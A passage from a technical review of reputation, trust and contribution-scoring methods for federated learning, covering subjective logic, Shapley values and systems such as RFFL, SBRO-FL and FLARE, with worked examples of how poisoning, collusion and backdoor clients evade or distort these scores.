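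The four clients with only some of the digits had unusual data but had done nothing wrong. Excluding them did little harm here because the four good clients had examples of every digit. But if the children's hospital is the only source of data on children, excluding it makes the model worse for them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that Reject on Negative Influence is poorly suited to non-IID data and call for better checks.

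### Later versions

*Towards a Secure and Reliable Federated Learning using Blockchain* (Moudoud, Cherkaoui and Khoukhi, 2022) presents SRB-FL, a system that splits the ledger into parallel chains, or shards. Each shard serves a group of clients that train one model. These clients also validate one another's updates, and so rate one another. Each shard combines its members' opinions of a client with opinions that other devices form by observing that client.

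SRB-FL goes back to calculating uncertainty from the number of rounds. It weights opinions by how certain they are and by how recent they are, with a weight that declines smoothly over time instead of dropping after three days. (The printed formula for belief contains an error. It counts part of the imaginary evidence twice, so seven good rounds and one bad give (0.8, 0.1, 0.2), which sums to 1.1.)

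Moudoud and colleagues report 96% accuracy in a digit-recognition test when all clients were reliable. With unreliable clients, SRB-FL reached 94%, and a basic blockchain system using ordinary subjective logic reached 84.6%. Over 60 minutes, a malicious client's score fell to 0.14 under SRB-FL and 0.26 under the basic system. It is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the scores, because a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the client under either system, and the two systems also had different ledgers.

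*FREB* (An, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for factories and companies that train models together. It combines multi-weight subjective logic with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit for a joint result among participants. The reputation score reflects a participant's activity, contribution to the model, stability and data quality, and helps determine who takes part. An and colleagues report that, on real-world datasets, the system reduced the effect of malicious participants while maintaining accuracy. Shapley values might fix a weakness of simple counting, since they can distinguish a client that improves the model a lot from one that barely passes the filter.

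### Publishers who lie

Second-hand opinions introduce a new risk of fraud, because a publisher can lie about a client. Kang and colleagues include the publisher's own opinion in the final score partly to guard against this. But in their scheme, a publisher's uncertainty does not shrink as it gains experience. If packet loss is the same for its own opinion and the recommendations, a publisher with a thousand rounds of first-hand evidence still weights the two equally.

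The frequency weights can further increase a dishonest publisher's influence. Suppose three honest publishers rate a bad client (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), for a score of 0.3, and a fourth, the client's accomplice, reports (0.9, 0, 0.1). With equal weights, the average opinion has a score of 0.46. If the accomplice deals with the client three times as often as with its other clients, its weight triples and the score rises to 0.63, which would put the client above a threshold of 0.5.

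Honest reports can outweigh false ones if there are enough of them. *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* simulated vehicles rating roadside units, based on the movements of San Francisco taxis. A malicious unit behaved well for five minutes and then began mistreating 50 honest vehicles, while ten colluding vehicles kept praising it. Its score still dropped sharply, and fell below the threshold sooner than under ordinary subjective logic. However, the honest vehicles outnumbered the colluding ones five to one and had experienced the misconduct directly.

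*Collusion-Resistant and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a subtler fraud. A client secretly gives its data to a dishonest publisher, who designs tasks to suit that data and runs them repeatedly. The client completes every task perfectly, so its good ratings are accurate in a sense, and checking them against its performance in those tasks would not reveal the fraud.

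The paper's defence is to rate the publishers too. A central authority compares the score each publisher gives a client with the average from the other publishers. If the score is higher by more than a set margin, the client becomes a suspect. The publisher's reliability is then

$$C = \alpha_1 S + \alpha_2 (1-F)$$

where *S* is 1 minus the average score it gave the suspects, *F* is the average share of its interactions that it had with each suspect, and the two weights sum to 1. A publisher that gives its one suspect a score of 0.9 and spends 60% of its interactions on it has a reliability of 0.25 with equal weights. Each client also gets a second number, its reputation reliability, based on the reliability of the publishers who rated it.

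The test had 50 clients, five of them colluding, and ten publishers, two of them dishonest. The colluding clients scored 0.75 under multi-weight subjective logic and 0.49 under the new scheme. Part of this drop comes from the researchers' choice to weight the dishonest publishers' ratings at 0.2. The score alone did not exclude the colluders, because every client passed the reputation threshold of 0.4. Requiring a reputation reliability of at least 0.59 did exclude them, since theirs was 0.57.

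This defence covers false praise but not slander. A publisher might slander a reliable client, for example to keep it for itself. The test only flags scores above the average, so a publisher who gives a good client 0.1 goes unnoticed. Slander can also make honest publishers look guilty. Suppose six of ten publishers rate a client 0.8 and the other four slander it with 0.1. For each honest publisher, the other nine ratings average 0.49, so its own rating is 0.31 above them, and a test with a margin of 0.3 would flag that publisher.

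The paper also weights each publisher's recommendations by how closely its past ratings agree with those of the publisher requesting them. This resembles discounting and should help against publishers that lie about every client, but it is probably much weaker against a publisher that rates 49 clients honestly and lies about one.

### Evidence counted twice

Fusion adds up the rounds behind each opinion, so the opinions have to be based on separate evidence. If a server fuses the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) with a copy of itself, it gets (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). Uncertainty almost halves and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.83, even though the copy contains no new evidence.

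Hearsay can also duplicate opinions. If B tells C about a client, C includes this in its own opinion, and A hears from both, then B's opinion reaches A twice. Jøsang therefore recommends that people pass on only first-hand experience. *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* does not follow this advice, because its vehicles publish final opinions that already include other vehicles' recommendations. The 2019 scheme fixes the problem by having publishers post only their first-hand opinions.

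First-hand evidence can overlap too. If two publishers use the same filter, and it wrongly flags the children's hospital because its patients are young, fusing their opinions counts the same mistake twice. Jøsang's *Fission of Opinions in Subjective Logic* describes both cumulative fusion and averaging fusion, which suits observers who share the same evidence. Kang and colleagues similarly average the recommendations before fusing them, so a hundred identical reports leave as much uncertainty as one. The drawback is that adding reports doesn't reduce uncertainty even when they are independent.

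Another problem with discounting is that the result depends on whether it happens before or after fusion. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Alice's opinion of Bob is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Bob studies the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday and forms the opinions (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If Alice discounts each opinion and then fuses them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If Bob fuses them first and Alice discounts the result, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449). The evidence is the same, but her uncertainty is lower in the first case because her trust in Bob is counted twice. In federated learning, a publisher that reports after every task would have more influence than one that reports the same rounds all at once.

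The usual advice is to arrange the calculation so that each opinion appears only once. Škorić and colleagues point out that some networks of recommendations don't allow this, so the server has to throw information away. They propose discounting the evidence instead of the opinion, so that the order of the steps no longer matters. If A accepts half of B's evidence, then seven good rounds and one bad become 3.5 and 0.5, which gives (0.583, 0.083, 0.333) and a score of 0.75.

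But the new rule may be more vulnerable to lies. Under the old rule, a recommender whom A rates at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) can never contribute more than two rounds' worth of evidence, however much it reports. If it reported 8,000 rounds under the new rule, it would contribute 4,000 and outweigh everything A had seen for itself. Škorić and colleagues left slander, self-promotion and Sybil attacks for future work, and note that experiments can't prove which rule is right, since there is no true reputation to compare the results with.

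(Some critics reject more than the discounting rule. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, argue that the foundations of subjective logic have serious defects.)

### A single server

Most of subjective logic goes unused when there is only one server. A company that trains a keyboard model on its own customers' phones has no other publishers to ask, so it has no second-hand opinions to discount or fuse. With a base rate of 0.5, its scores are the same as beta scores.

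The server still gains an explicit measure of uncertainty, which it can use to treat newcomers differently. For example, it could withhold full weight from a client until *u* falls to 0.2, which takes eight rounds. The choice of limit depends on the forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.9, a client never has more than ten rounds' worth of evidence, so *u* never falls below about 0.17, and with a limit of 0.15 no client would ever receive full weight.

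Even with several servers, recommendations matter mainly when a client is new to a server, provided that uncertainty depends on the amount of evidence. If a server has seen 45 good rounds and five bad ones from a client, the client's score is 0.885, and adding B's discounted opinion from the earlier example changes it to 0.884. The same opinion would raise a client with no record at that server from 0.5 to 0.65, so a false recommendation also helps new clients most.

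## Scoring clients by what they contribute

Contribution scores measure how much each update improved the model, which counting good and bad rounds does not. Researchers developed them mainly to divide rewards fairly, for example the earnings from a model that several insurers train together. Some reputation systems now use the same scores to decide which clients to trust.

A contribution score combines whether a client is honest with whether its update is useful. Two general hospitals with very similar patients can both be honest, but once one has joined, the other adds little. A free-rider that sends back a copy of the shared model is dishonest but does the model almost no harm. A client can also be both dishonest and useful if it plants a backdoor while training properly on good data.

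Clients can also be useful in different ways. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored clients separately on how much they contributed to the model's accuracy, its equal treatment of different groups, its stability under random noise and its resistance to inputs altered to fool it. With 20 clients, the rank correlation between the accuracy score and each of the others was at most 0.08 in absolute value. With four clients, the correlations were larger, and on one image task the clients that contributed most to accuracy tended to contribute least to resistance to altered inputs.

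### Three measures

The cheapest measure is the cosine similarity between a client's update $g_i$ and the combined update $g$:

$$\text{similarity}_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Unlike in FLTrust, the reference comes from the clients, so the server needs no data of its own.

A server that does have some held-out data, which no client trained on, can measure accuracy directly. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy gained by adding the updates of a group *S* to the current model, and let *N* be the group of all clients. The leave-one-out score is the accuracy lost when client *i* is missing:

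$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A simpler option is to test each client's own model. *FedAVE* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) divides that model's accuracy by a measure of how much the distribution of its errors differs between the client's data and the held-out data, then uses the result to update a moving average. This favours clients whose data resemble the server's. Clients can also lie about the results on their private data, because only they can run the model on it.

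The third measure is the Shapley value. Imagine that the clients join one at a time, and credit each with the rise in accuracy when it joins. The Shapley value is the client's average credit over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here π runs through all the orders of the *n* clients, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the group that joined before client *i*.

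Suppose A and B are general hospitals with similar patients, and C is a children's hospital. A or B alone raises accuracy by 20 points, and C alone by 10. A and B together raise it by 22, either of them with C by 30, and all three by 32. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 10 |
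| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 10 |

To compare this with similarity, suppose that A and B send identical updates and C sends one of the same length at right angles to theirs. The three measures then disagree:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average update | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 2 | 10 |
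| Shapley value | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Similarity scoring gives the children's hospital half the score of the others because it is outnumbered. Leave-one-out gives A and B almost no credit because each can replace the other, and its scores add up to only 14 of the 32 points. Shapley values add up to all 32. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that shares out the whole gain, treats interchangeable clients equally, gives nothing to a client that never changes the result, and produces scores that can be added across different tests.

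*Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (2023) uses the similarity score as a quick approximation to a Shapley value in which a group's worth is its agreement with the combined update. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, so even a good approximation can give the children's hospital a low score.

### The cost of the Shapley value

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the accuracy of every possible group of clients. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives the number of groups as $2^n$ for $n$ clients, which is eight for three clients, 1,024 for ten and over a million for 20. In the original version of the method, the server would have to train a separate model for each group.

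Wang, Rausch and colleagues avoid the retraining. Their server combines the updates it has already received in a round in every possible way and tests each combination to calculate each client's value. It then adds up each client's values over the rounds. With many clients, the server can save tests by sampling random orders of clients instead of testing every combination. By their formula, estimating every client's value to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 tests per round for ten clients, which is more than testing every combination would take. For 100 clients, sampling takes about 166,000 tests per round, while testing every combination would take more than $10^{30}$.

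Adding up Shapley values across rounds inflates the totals of clients picked early, because the model improves most at the start. When Wang, Rausch and colleagues divided each round's values by their overall size, clients with mislabeled data became much easier to identify. A reputation system that accumulates Shapley values without this adjustment would have the same bias.

### Which measure finds attackers

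The Shapley value is the fairest of the three measures, but it isn't necessarily the best at detecting dishonest clients. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) trained an image model with four honest clients and one attacker, and expressed each client's score as a share of the total. Under a similarity score smoothed over past rounds, an attacker who flipped labels received 0.188 and each honest client received 0.203. When the attacker reversed its updates instead, the gap was wider, with 0.145 for the attacker and 0.214 for each honest client.

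An approximate Shapley value barely distinguished the label-flipping client from the honest ones. The attacker scored 0.192, while the honest clients ranged from 0.191 to 0.222, and scores varied by around 0.04 to 0.06 between runs. When the server also used Zeno, a filter that tests updates on trusted data, the attacker's average score was the highest of the five clients. Pejo and colleagues suggest that the filter had already removed most of the harm, so there was little left for the Shapley value to detect.

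The test conditions favored similarity scoring, since four honest clients with the same kind of data produce a good reference. In another experiment, which had no attackers and very uneven data, similarity scores mostly reflected how much data each client had. A client with 51% of the examples got 56% of the credit, although its approximate Shapley value was slightly below an equal share.

### Robust and Fair Federated Learning

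Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, built a complete system on similarity scores, called Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL). They had in mind competitors such as banks, where a large bank may refuse to join if a small one receives an equally good model. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It scales all the updates to the same length and adds them together, with the clients' reputations as weights.
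2. It measures the cosine similarity between each client's update and this combined update.
3. It multiplies the client's old reputation by 0.95 and adds 0.05 times the similarity. The reputations are shares that sum to 1.
4. It permanently removes any client whose reputation is below 1/(3*N*), where *N* is the number of clients. This is a third of an equal share.
5. It sends the client with the highest reputation the whole combined update. A client with half that reputation gets only the half of the parameters with the largest changes.

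Each client adds what it receives to its own model, so low scorers end up with weaker models. The server needs no held-out data.

Keeping the sum of reputations at 1 makes past reputation fade faster than the forgetting factor of 0.95 would alone. Suppose ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.5 in every round and two free-riders have a similarity of 0. Before rescaling, the reputations sum to 0.95 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, so each round multiplies a free-rider's reputation by 0.95/1.2, or about 0.79. The reputation falls below a third of its starting value after five rounds, compared with 22 without rescaling.

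In Xu and Lyu's experiments, the server did remove free-riders within five rounds. Their main tests used handwritten digits, ten honest clients and two bad ones. The free-riders sent random numbers. Other attackers multiplied their updates by −100, or replaced some of the values with their reciprocals. The table shows the accuracy of the honest clients' models when all clients had similar data:

| Method | Free-riders | Rescaling by −100 | Reciprocals |
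|---|---|---|---|
| RFFL | 91–94% | 92–94% | 92–94% |
| Federated averaging | 97% | 10% | 9% |
| Multi-Krum | 57–64% | 10% | 17% |
| Median | 1% | 10–48% | 1% |

RFFL is the only method that works in all three columns, but two of the baseline results make the comparison less convincing. Guessing a digit at random gives 10% accuracy, so something probably went wrong with the median filter, which scores 1%. Multi-Krum's 10% is also surprising. Krum's rule should easily reject an update that is 100 times too long and points backwards, because it lies far from all the honest ones.

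Memory probably doesn't explain the result under rescaling either. Scaling the updates to equal length turns a factor of −100 into −1, so each attacker's reversed update is no larger than an honest client's. The ten honest clients would probably have outweighed the two attackers even without reputations.

Removing the free-riders did not improve the model, since federated averaging kept them and still reached 97% accuracy. It did make the system fairer, because free-riders no longer receive a model they did not help to train. Fairness was measured as the correlation between how well clients did alone and how well they did after collaborating. With ten clients and uneven amounts of digit data, this correlation was 0.98 for RFFL and 0.77 for federated averaging.

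Attackers who relabeled 1s as 7s were harder to catch. RFFL did not remove all of them, because a client that mislabels only one of the ten digits still sends a mostly normal update. Two such attackers did little damage under RFFL, but the same was true under federated averaging and Multi-Krum.

### The circularity problem

Xu and Lyu then raised the number of label-flippers to 11, against ten honest clients. Federated averaging now misread 49% of the 1s as 7s. RFFL misread none, and its best honest client reached 93.5% accuracy. (Multi-Krum did slightly better, with 96.3%.)

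In RFFL's result, the server removed the honest clients and left the attackers in control of the shared training. The result still looks like a success because the honest clients' accuracy stayed high. They went on training alone, where the attackers' updates couldn't reach them, and the task is easy enough for a client to reach about 91% without help. The defence would have failed completely if the product had been the server's model, as it is for a phone keyboard.

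As a simplified example, suppose training has settled everything except the 1s, and only one parameter is still changing. Ten honest clients send updates that raise it, and 11 attackers send updates that lower it by the same amount. With equal reputations, the combined update is (10 − 11)/21, which is slightly negative, so the attackers have a similarity of +1 and the honest clients −1. Each honest client's reputation becomes 0.95/21 − 0.05, or about −0.005. This is below the removal threshold of 1/63, so the server removes all ten honest clients after one round. If one of the attackers had been honest, the server would have removed the other ten attackers instead.

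This scoring is circular because the combined update used to judge the clients comes from those same clients. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, call the combined model an "unreliable anchor" for this reason. Reputation weights can make the problem worse, because the group with more total reputation has more influence on the next combined update. For example, four attackers with reputations of 0.15 each outweigh ten honest clients with 0.04 each. In extra runs with five honest clients and two, five or ten label-flippers, Xu and Lyu found that almost every run ended with only attackers left, so attackers may not need a majority.

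A client can also raise its score by predicting the reference. In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe a client with poor data that extrapolates from the last few shared models and sends its prediction as its update. They tested this against five scoring methods, including RFFL, leave-one-out and a Shapley value. In one test, against a method that scores each client by its model's accuracy, the client rose from last to second out of ten. The shared model's accuracy hardly changed, so the client gained a high score without doing harm or contributing its own data.

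Held-out data provide an outside reference, but the scores depend on which data are chosen. If they include no records from children, the children's hospital may appear to contribute nothing. Clients may also learn what the data are. Pejo and colleagues showed that an attacker that knew the other clients' updates and 1–3% of the held-out data could lower a rival's score, but it needed the full set to raise its own.

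Jaramillo Velez and colleagues instead build each client's score from the other clients' reports. Their method works with secure aggregation, because a client that knows the combined update can subtract its own. Each client reports how much the others add to its update, and how much they achieve without it. The server averages the two figures and divides the result equally among the others. In the hospital example, B reports 12 and 30, which gives A and C 10.5 each. C reports 22 and 22, which gives A and B 11 each. A's final score is the average of 10.5 and 11, or 10.75. B also gets 10.75, and C gets 10.5. All three scores are close to the clients' Shapley values.

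With this method, no client can directly change its own score. But a client that contributes nothing still receives a share of the credit, which is a serious drawback if the score is meant to expose free-riders. The method also assumes that clients don't collude.

### Shapley values with a memory

*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) introduces SBRO-FL, which scores clients using held-out data and a long-term reputation. Clients state a price for taking part, and the server picks the group with the highest total score that it can afford. The server halves a client's score for each time it picked that client in the last five rounds, so that others get a chance.

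After the round, the server calculates exact Shapley values. A client with a positive value gains reputation, and gains more if it contributed a lot for its price. A client with a zero or negative value loses reputation, and the penalty grows exponentially with its number of recent failures.

The server then converts reputation *R* into a score by comparing it with the average, $\bar R$. The conversion follows prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains:

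$$z(R) = \begin{cases} (R-\bar R)^{0.15} & \text{if } R > \bar R\\ -(\bar R-R)^{0.3} & \text{if } R \le \bar R \end{cases}$$

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the worst clients would get high scores.)

With these exponents, losses count for more than gains, as Fei and colleagues intend, only when the difference from the average exceeds 1. A client 0.5 above the average scores +0.90, while one 0.5 below scores −0.81. The formula also rises very steeply near the average. A client 0.01 above it scores 0.50 and one a full point above scores only 1, so in practice the score mostly separates clients above the average from those below it.

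Fei and colleagues tested the system with 40 clients, of whom 32 had between 60% and 90% of their labels flipped. The budget covered about four clients per round, so the exact Shapley values needed only about 16 tests. Average accuracy over four image datasets after 300 rounds was:

| Selection | Similar prices | Bad clients cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| SBRO-FL | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random clients within budget | 69.2% | 65.3% |
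| Random clients with clean labels | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| All clients | 65.4% | 65.1% |

SBRO-FL came within about two points of a server that was told in advance which clients had clean labels. Only eight of the 40 clients were good, so a reference built from the clients would probably have favoured the bad ones. Early in training, SBRO-FL did worse than random selection because it had not yet identified the reliable clients.

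The experiment did not include a per-round filter that used the same held-out data, so it doesn't show how much the reputation added. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the components separately. They also did not test backdoors, which are a harder problem for any score based on accuracy.

### Why a backdoor client can score well

A backdoor doesn't show up in accuracy tests because the server's held-out data almost certainly contain no inputs with the attacker's trigger. An attacker can train on plenty of good data and a few triggered examples, so that its update makes the model more accurate on everything the server tests. An honest client with a small or unusual dataset may well score lower than the attacker.

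Suppose a model's true worth is its accuracy on ordinary inputs minus the harm it does on inputs containing an attacker's trigger. Because Shapley values add up across tests, a client's true score is its score for accuracy minus its score for harm. An attacker with 11 points for accuracy and 40 for harm has a true score of −29, but a server that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the harm, so it records 11.

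Scoring clients by how similar their updates are to the combined update can miss a backdoor. Suppose an honest update would have a similarity of 0.8, and an attacker adds a backdoor component 30% as long as that update, at right angles to both it and the combined update. The similarity falls only to 0.77, and the scores of honest clients with non-IID data can easily differ by more than that.

A reputation system adds up these good scores, so the attacker's reputation rises with each round of useful work. In a system like RFFL, a higher reputation gives the attacker's updates more weight, including the part that carries the backdoor.

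Wang, Rausch and colleagues, however, found that low Shapley values identified malicious clients better than leave-one-out did when an attacker controlled 30% of the clients. This is probably because 20 of the 64 images in each of the attackers' training batches carried the backdoor, which left fewer images for learning the ordinary task. Some honest clients also scored low when the data was non-IID, although correcting for the size of each round's values helped considerably. An attacker who put the backdoor in fewer images would presumably be harder to find.

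When attackers scale up their updates to replace the shared model, those updates may lose some accuracy on the model's ordinary task, so a server could check for low accuracy. But *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that this check failed on image models because honest clients' updates often had very low accuracy too.

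## Turning scores into weights, selection and exclusion

The server can use reputation scores to weight clients' updates in the average, to choose who trains in the next round, or to remove clients whose scores fall too low. If it removes clients, it also needs a rule for readmitting them.

Adaptive Federated Averaging uses scores as weights, whereas *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) uses them only to select clients. To score a client, the server measures how much each of its updates reduces the model's error on validation data, averages the results over the client's recent rounds, and adds a bonus that grows slowly with the number of rounds the client has joined. The server favours high scorers but also tries other clients, since it can't measure a client's usefulness without selecting it. In a test with 100 clients learning to detect network intrusions, the system needed up to 36% fewer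 rounds to reach 80% accuracy. *VARS-FL* assumes that all clients are honest, so its benefit is faster training rather than security.

Some systems use the score both to select clients and to weight them. In *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025), a client's chance of selection and its weight once selected are both proportional to its reputation. A client with half the reputation of another takes part about half as often and counts half as much when it does, so it has roughly a quarter of the influence over many rounds.

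Removal is the strongest measure, and some systems make it permanent, as Robust and Fair Federated Learning does.

### Hard and soft exclusion with five clients

Suppose five hospitals have equal amounts of data and the model has one parameter. A, B and C are general hospitals, D is a children's hospital, and E is malicious. With this information, a server would average the first four updates and get +0.425. The table compares three rules that use scores instead. The third gives full weight to updates with scores of 0.5 or more, no weight to those with scores below 0.25, and a weight of twice the score to those in between.

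| Client | Update | Score | Weight with hard removal below 0.5 | Weight equal to score | Weight with three bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | +0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | +0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| D | +0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| E | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.41 |

Hard removal stops the attack, but the model learns nothing from the children's hospital. Using the score as the weight keeps the hospital but does worse overall, because E still has 6% of the weight and sends a large update. The three bands come closest to the result honest participants alone would produce.

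They do so only because E scores lower than D. If E also scored 0.4, the three bands would give −0.01, while hard removal would still give +0.30. Soft exclusion therefore depends more than hard removal does on the score ranking suspicious clients correctly.

It also needs a limit on the length of updates. If E sent −20, using the score as the weight would give −0.87. Clipping every update to the median length (0.3 here) prevents this, but it also cuts the children's hospital's update from 0.8 to 0.3. The loss is smaller in a model with many parameters, because clipping shortens an update without changing its direction.

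### How FLARE scores and sorts clients

The three bands come from FLARE, the system by Younesi and colleagues. Every client starts at 0.5, and the server scores it on three evidence signals:

- Consistency is the cosine similarity between the client's update and a running average of its own earlier updates. The server smooths it over time, giving 70% of the weight to the old value.
- Statistical anomaly is based on how far the update lies from the round's mean, measuring each parameter relative to its usual spread. A distance of up to 2.5 scores 1, and the score then falls exponentially, to 0.37 at a distance of 4.5.
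- Temporal behaviour combines how often the client has taken part recently (70%) with how steady its response times are (30%).

(The anomaly formula adds up differences over all parameters. For the 431,000 parameters of FLARE's digit model, a typical honest update would be more than 600 away, so the code presumably rescales the distance.)

The consistency signal should help the children's hospital, whose odd updates resemble its earlier ones, but it should also help an attacker who flips the same labels from the first round onward. Younesi and colleagues nevertheless call it the main signal against label flipping. They also say that it monitors an update's effect on the model's performance, but the formula does not include that effect.

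The server combines the signals into one score, with weights that change from round to round. A signal gets more weight if it currently separates trusted clients from suspicious ones. Consistency gets more weight late in training, when honest updates should vary less, and the anomaly signal gets more weight when the server has recently received scaled-up updates.

The server then compares the score with an adaptive threshold:

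$$\Theta_t = 0.5 + 0.4\,c_t - 0.5\,a_t$$

Here $c_t$ measures how far the model has settled and $a_t$ is the share of clients that look suspicious. The server trusts clients that score at or above the threshold and gives them a weight of 1. It treats clients between half the threshold and the threshold as suspicious, and gives them a weight equal to their score divided by the threshold. It excludes the rest as untrusted. For example, if $c_t$ is 0.5 and $a_t$ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 and the server excludes clients that score below 0.3.

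The threshold falls when more clients look suspicious, which is meant to avoid filtering too much during an attack. But an attacker could exploit this by having some of its clients misbehave openly. If these made up 30% of all clients, the threshold would fall by 0.15 for the attacker's remaining clients.

After each round, a client's score rises by 0.05 for good behaviour or falls by 0.15 for suspicious behaviour. One bad round therefore cancels three good ones, so an attacker can misbehave in one round out of four without a net loss in score.

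The paper is inconsistent about the weights. Its formula for the average multiplies each client's data by that client's score, even for trusted clients, instead of using the weights of the three bands. In the five-client example, the formula would give +0.36 instead of +0.41.

### What FLARE achieved

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-10. The server picked ten clients in each of 200 rounds, so a client took part about 20 times on average. To see what each part contributes, they removed the parts one at a time. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients sent random noise:

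| Version | Accuracy with 5% malicious | Accuracy with 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Without soft exclusion | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| Without multiple signals | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Without the adaptive threshold | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| Without reputation decay | 87.9% | 80.0% |
| Without privacy noise | 90.4% | 83.3% |

Soft exclusion matters most, and it adds about as much accuracy with 5% malicious clients as with 30%. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from keeping honest clients' data rather than from stopping attackers. Reputation decay, which stops clients from quickly regaining trust, adds about five points of accuracy when 30% of clients are malicious.

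In the last row, removing the random noise that FLARE's clients add to their updates for privacy reduced accuracy by about two points. This is strange because such noise normally makes a model worse, so the smaller differences in the table are harder to trust.

FLARE did much worse against ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), an attack in which colluding clients estimate the average and spread of honest updates and send a harmful update that stays within the normal variation. The reported F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 0.293. F1 combines the TPR with precision (the share of flagged clients that are malicious). A perfect detector scores 1.

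*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) shows why this kind of attack is so hard to detect. In its tests on medical images, the attackers' updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the reference direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. A reputation system that rewards similarity would score these attackers higher than honest clients.

However, FLARE's F1 scores may not measure detection. The same table gives an F1 of 0.855 for CIFAR-10 with no attack, but a detector can't correctly flag any malicious clients when there are none, so its F1 would be zero or undefined. The ALIE scores on the three datasets, 0.863, 0.226 and 0.293, also match the model accuracies of 86.3%, 22.6% and 29.3% in another table. The F1 column probably measures how well the model classified images. Accuracies of 22.6% and 29.3% would still be a serious failure, since guessing among ten classes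 gives 10%.

Another problem is that the pseudo-code overwrites its own score adjustments. At the end of a round, it adds 0.05 to a client's score or subtracts 0.15, but the next time the server picks that client, it recalculates the score from the three signals. If the code works this way, the adjustments can affect which clients get picked but not how much a picked client's update counts. The pseudo-code also adjusts the scores of clients that didn't take part. About 90 clients per round would rise or fall based only on whether their old score was above half the threshold, so a client below that level would keep falling even if it had done nothing since. Removing reputation decay did change the results, so the real code may well differ.

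### Honest clients with unusual data

A filter that wrongly flags the children's hospital once tends to flag it again, and a reputation system can then exclude the hospital because of these repeated mistakes.

Large penalties speed this up. If FLARE's gains and losses work as the text describes, a client that the server flags in a share *f* of its rounds changes by an average of

$$0.05(1-f) - 0.15f = 0.05 - 0.2f$$

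per round. This is negative when *f* is above 25%. A general hospital flagged in 10% of rounds gains 0.03 per round. A children's hospital flagged in 60% loses 0.07, so with a threshold of 0.5 it falls from its starting score to the exclusion limit in about four rounds, instead of settling near 0.4 as its beta score would.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules for combining updates, using medical data divided the way real hospitals hold it. Even with no attacker, the median and similar rules tended to give the least influence to hospitals whose updates were farthest from the others, and these could be small or large. On heart disease data, the hospital with the least influence was the smallest, a Swiss one with 30 training records. Under the median, it had about half of an equal share of influence. On skin images, it was the largest centre, which held 53%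 of the training images but also had about half of an equal share. Accuracy on the skin images, averaged over lesion types, was 44.3% with the median and 49.6% with a plain average.

These rules keep no record of earlier rounds, so a hospital can lose influence but not its membership. Malkani found that leaving out Cleveland, which had 41% of the records in the heart data, reduced the median's accuracy by 19 points. The result was almost the same when Cleveland attacked instead. Wrongly excluding a large hospital can therefore do about as much damage as that hospital could do by attacking a protected model. It can also make the model less accurate for the excluded hospital's own patients. In the worst case on the heart data, leaving out the Hungarian hospital reduced accuracy on its patients by 34 points.

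Abed and colleagues compared their system, PoCQ, with two earlier ones, VBFL and LBFL. PoCQ checks the length and direction of an update against a small sample of others, while VBFL and LBFL test updates on the checkers' own data. Each run had 16 honest and four malicious clients with non-IID data. The last two columns add up the results for five attacks:

| System | Honest updates kept out with no attack | Honest clients excluded at some point | Malicious clients excluded at some point |
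|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 0.5% | 4 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| VBFL | 10.4% | 25 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| LBFL | 80.8% | 42 of 80 | 12 of 20 |

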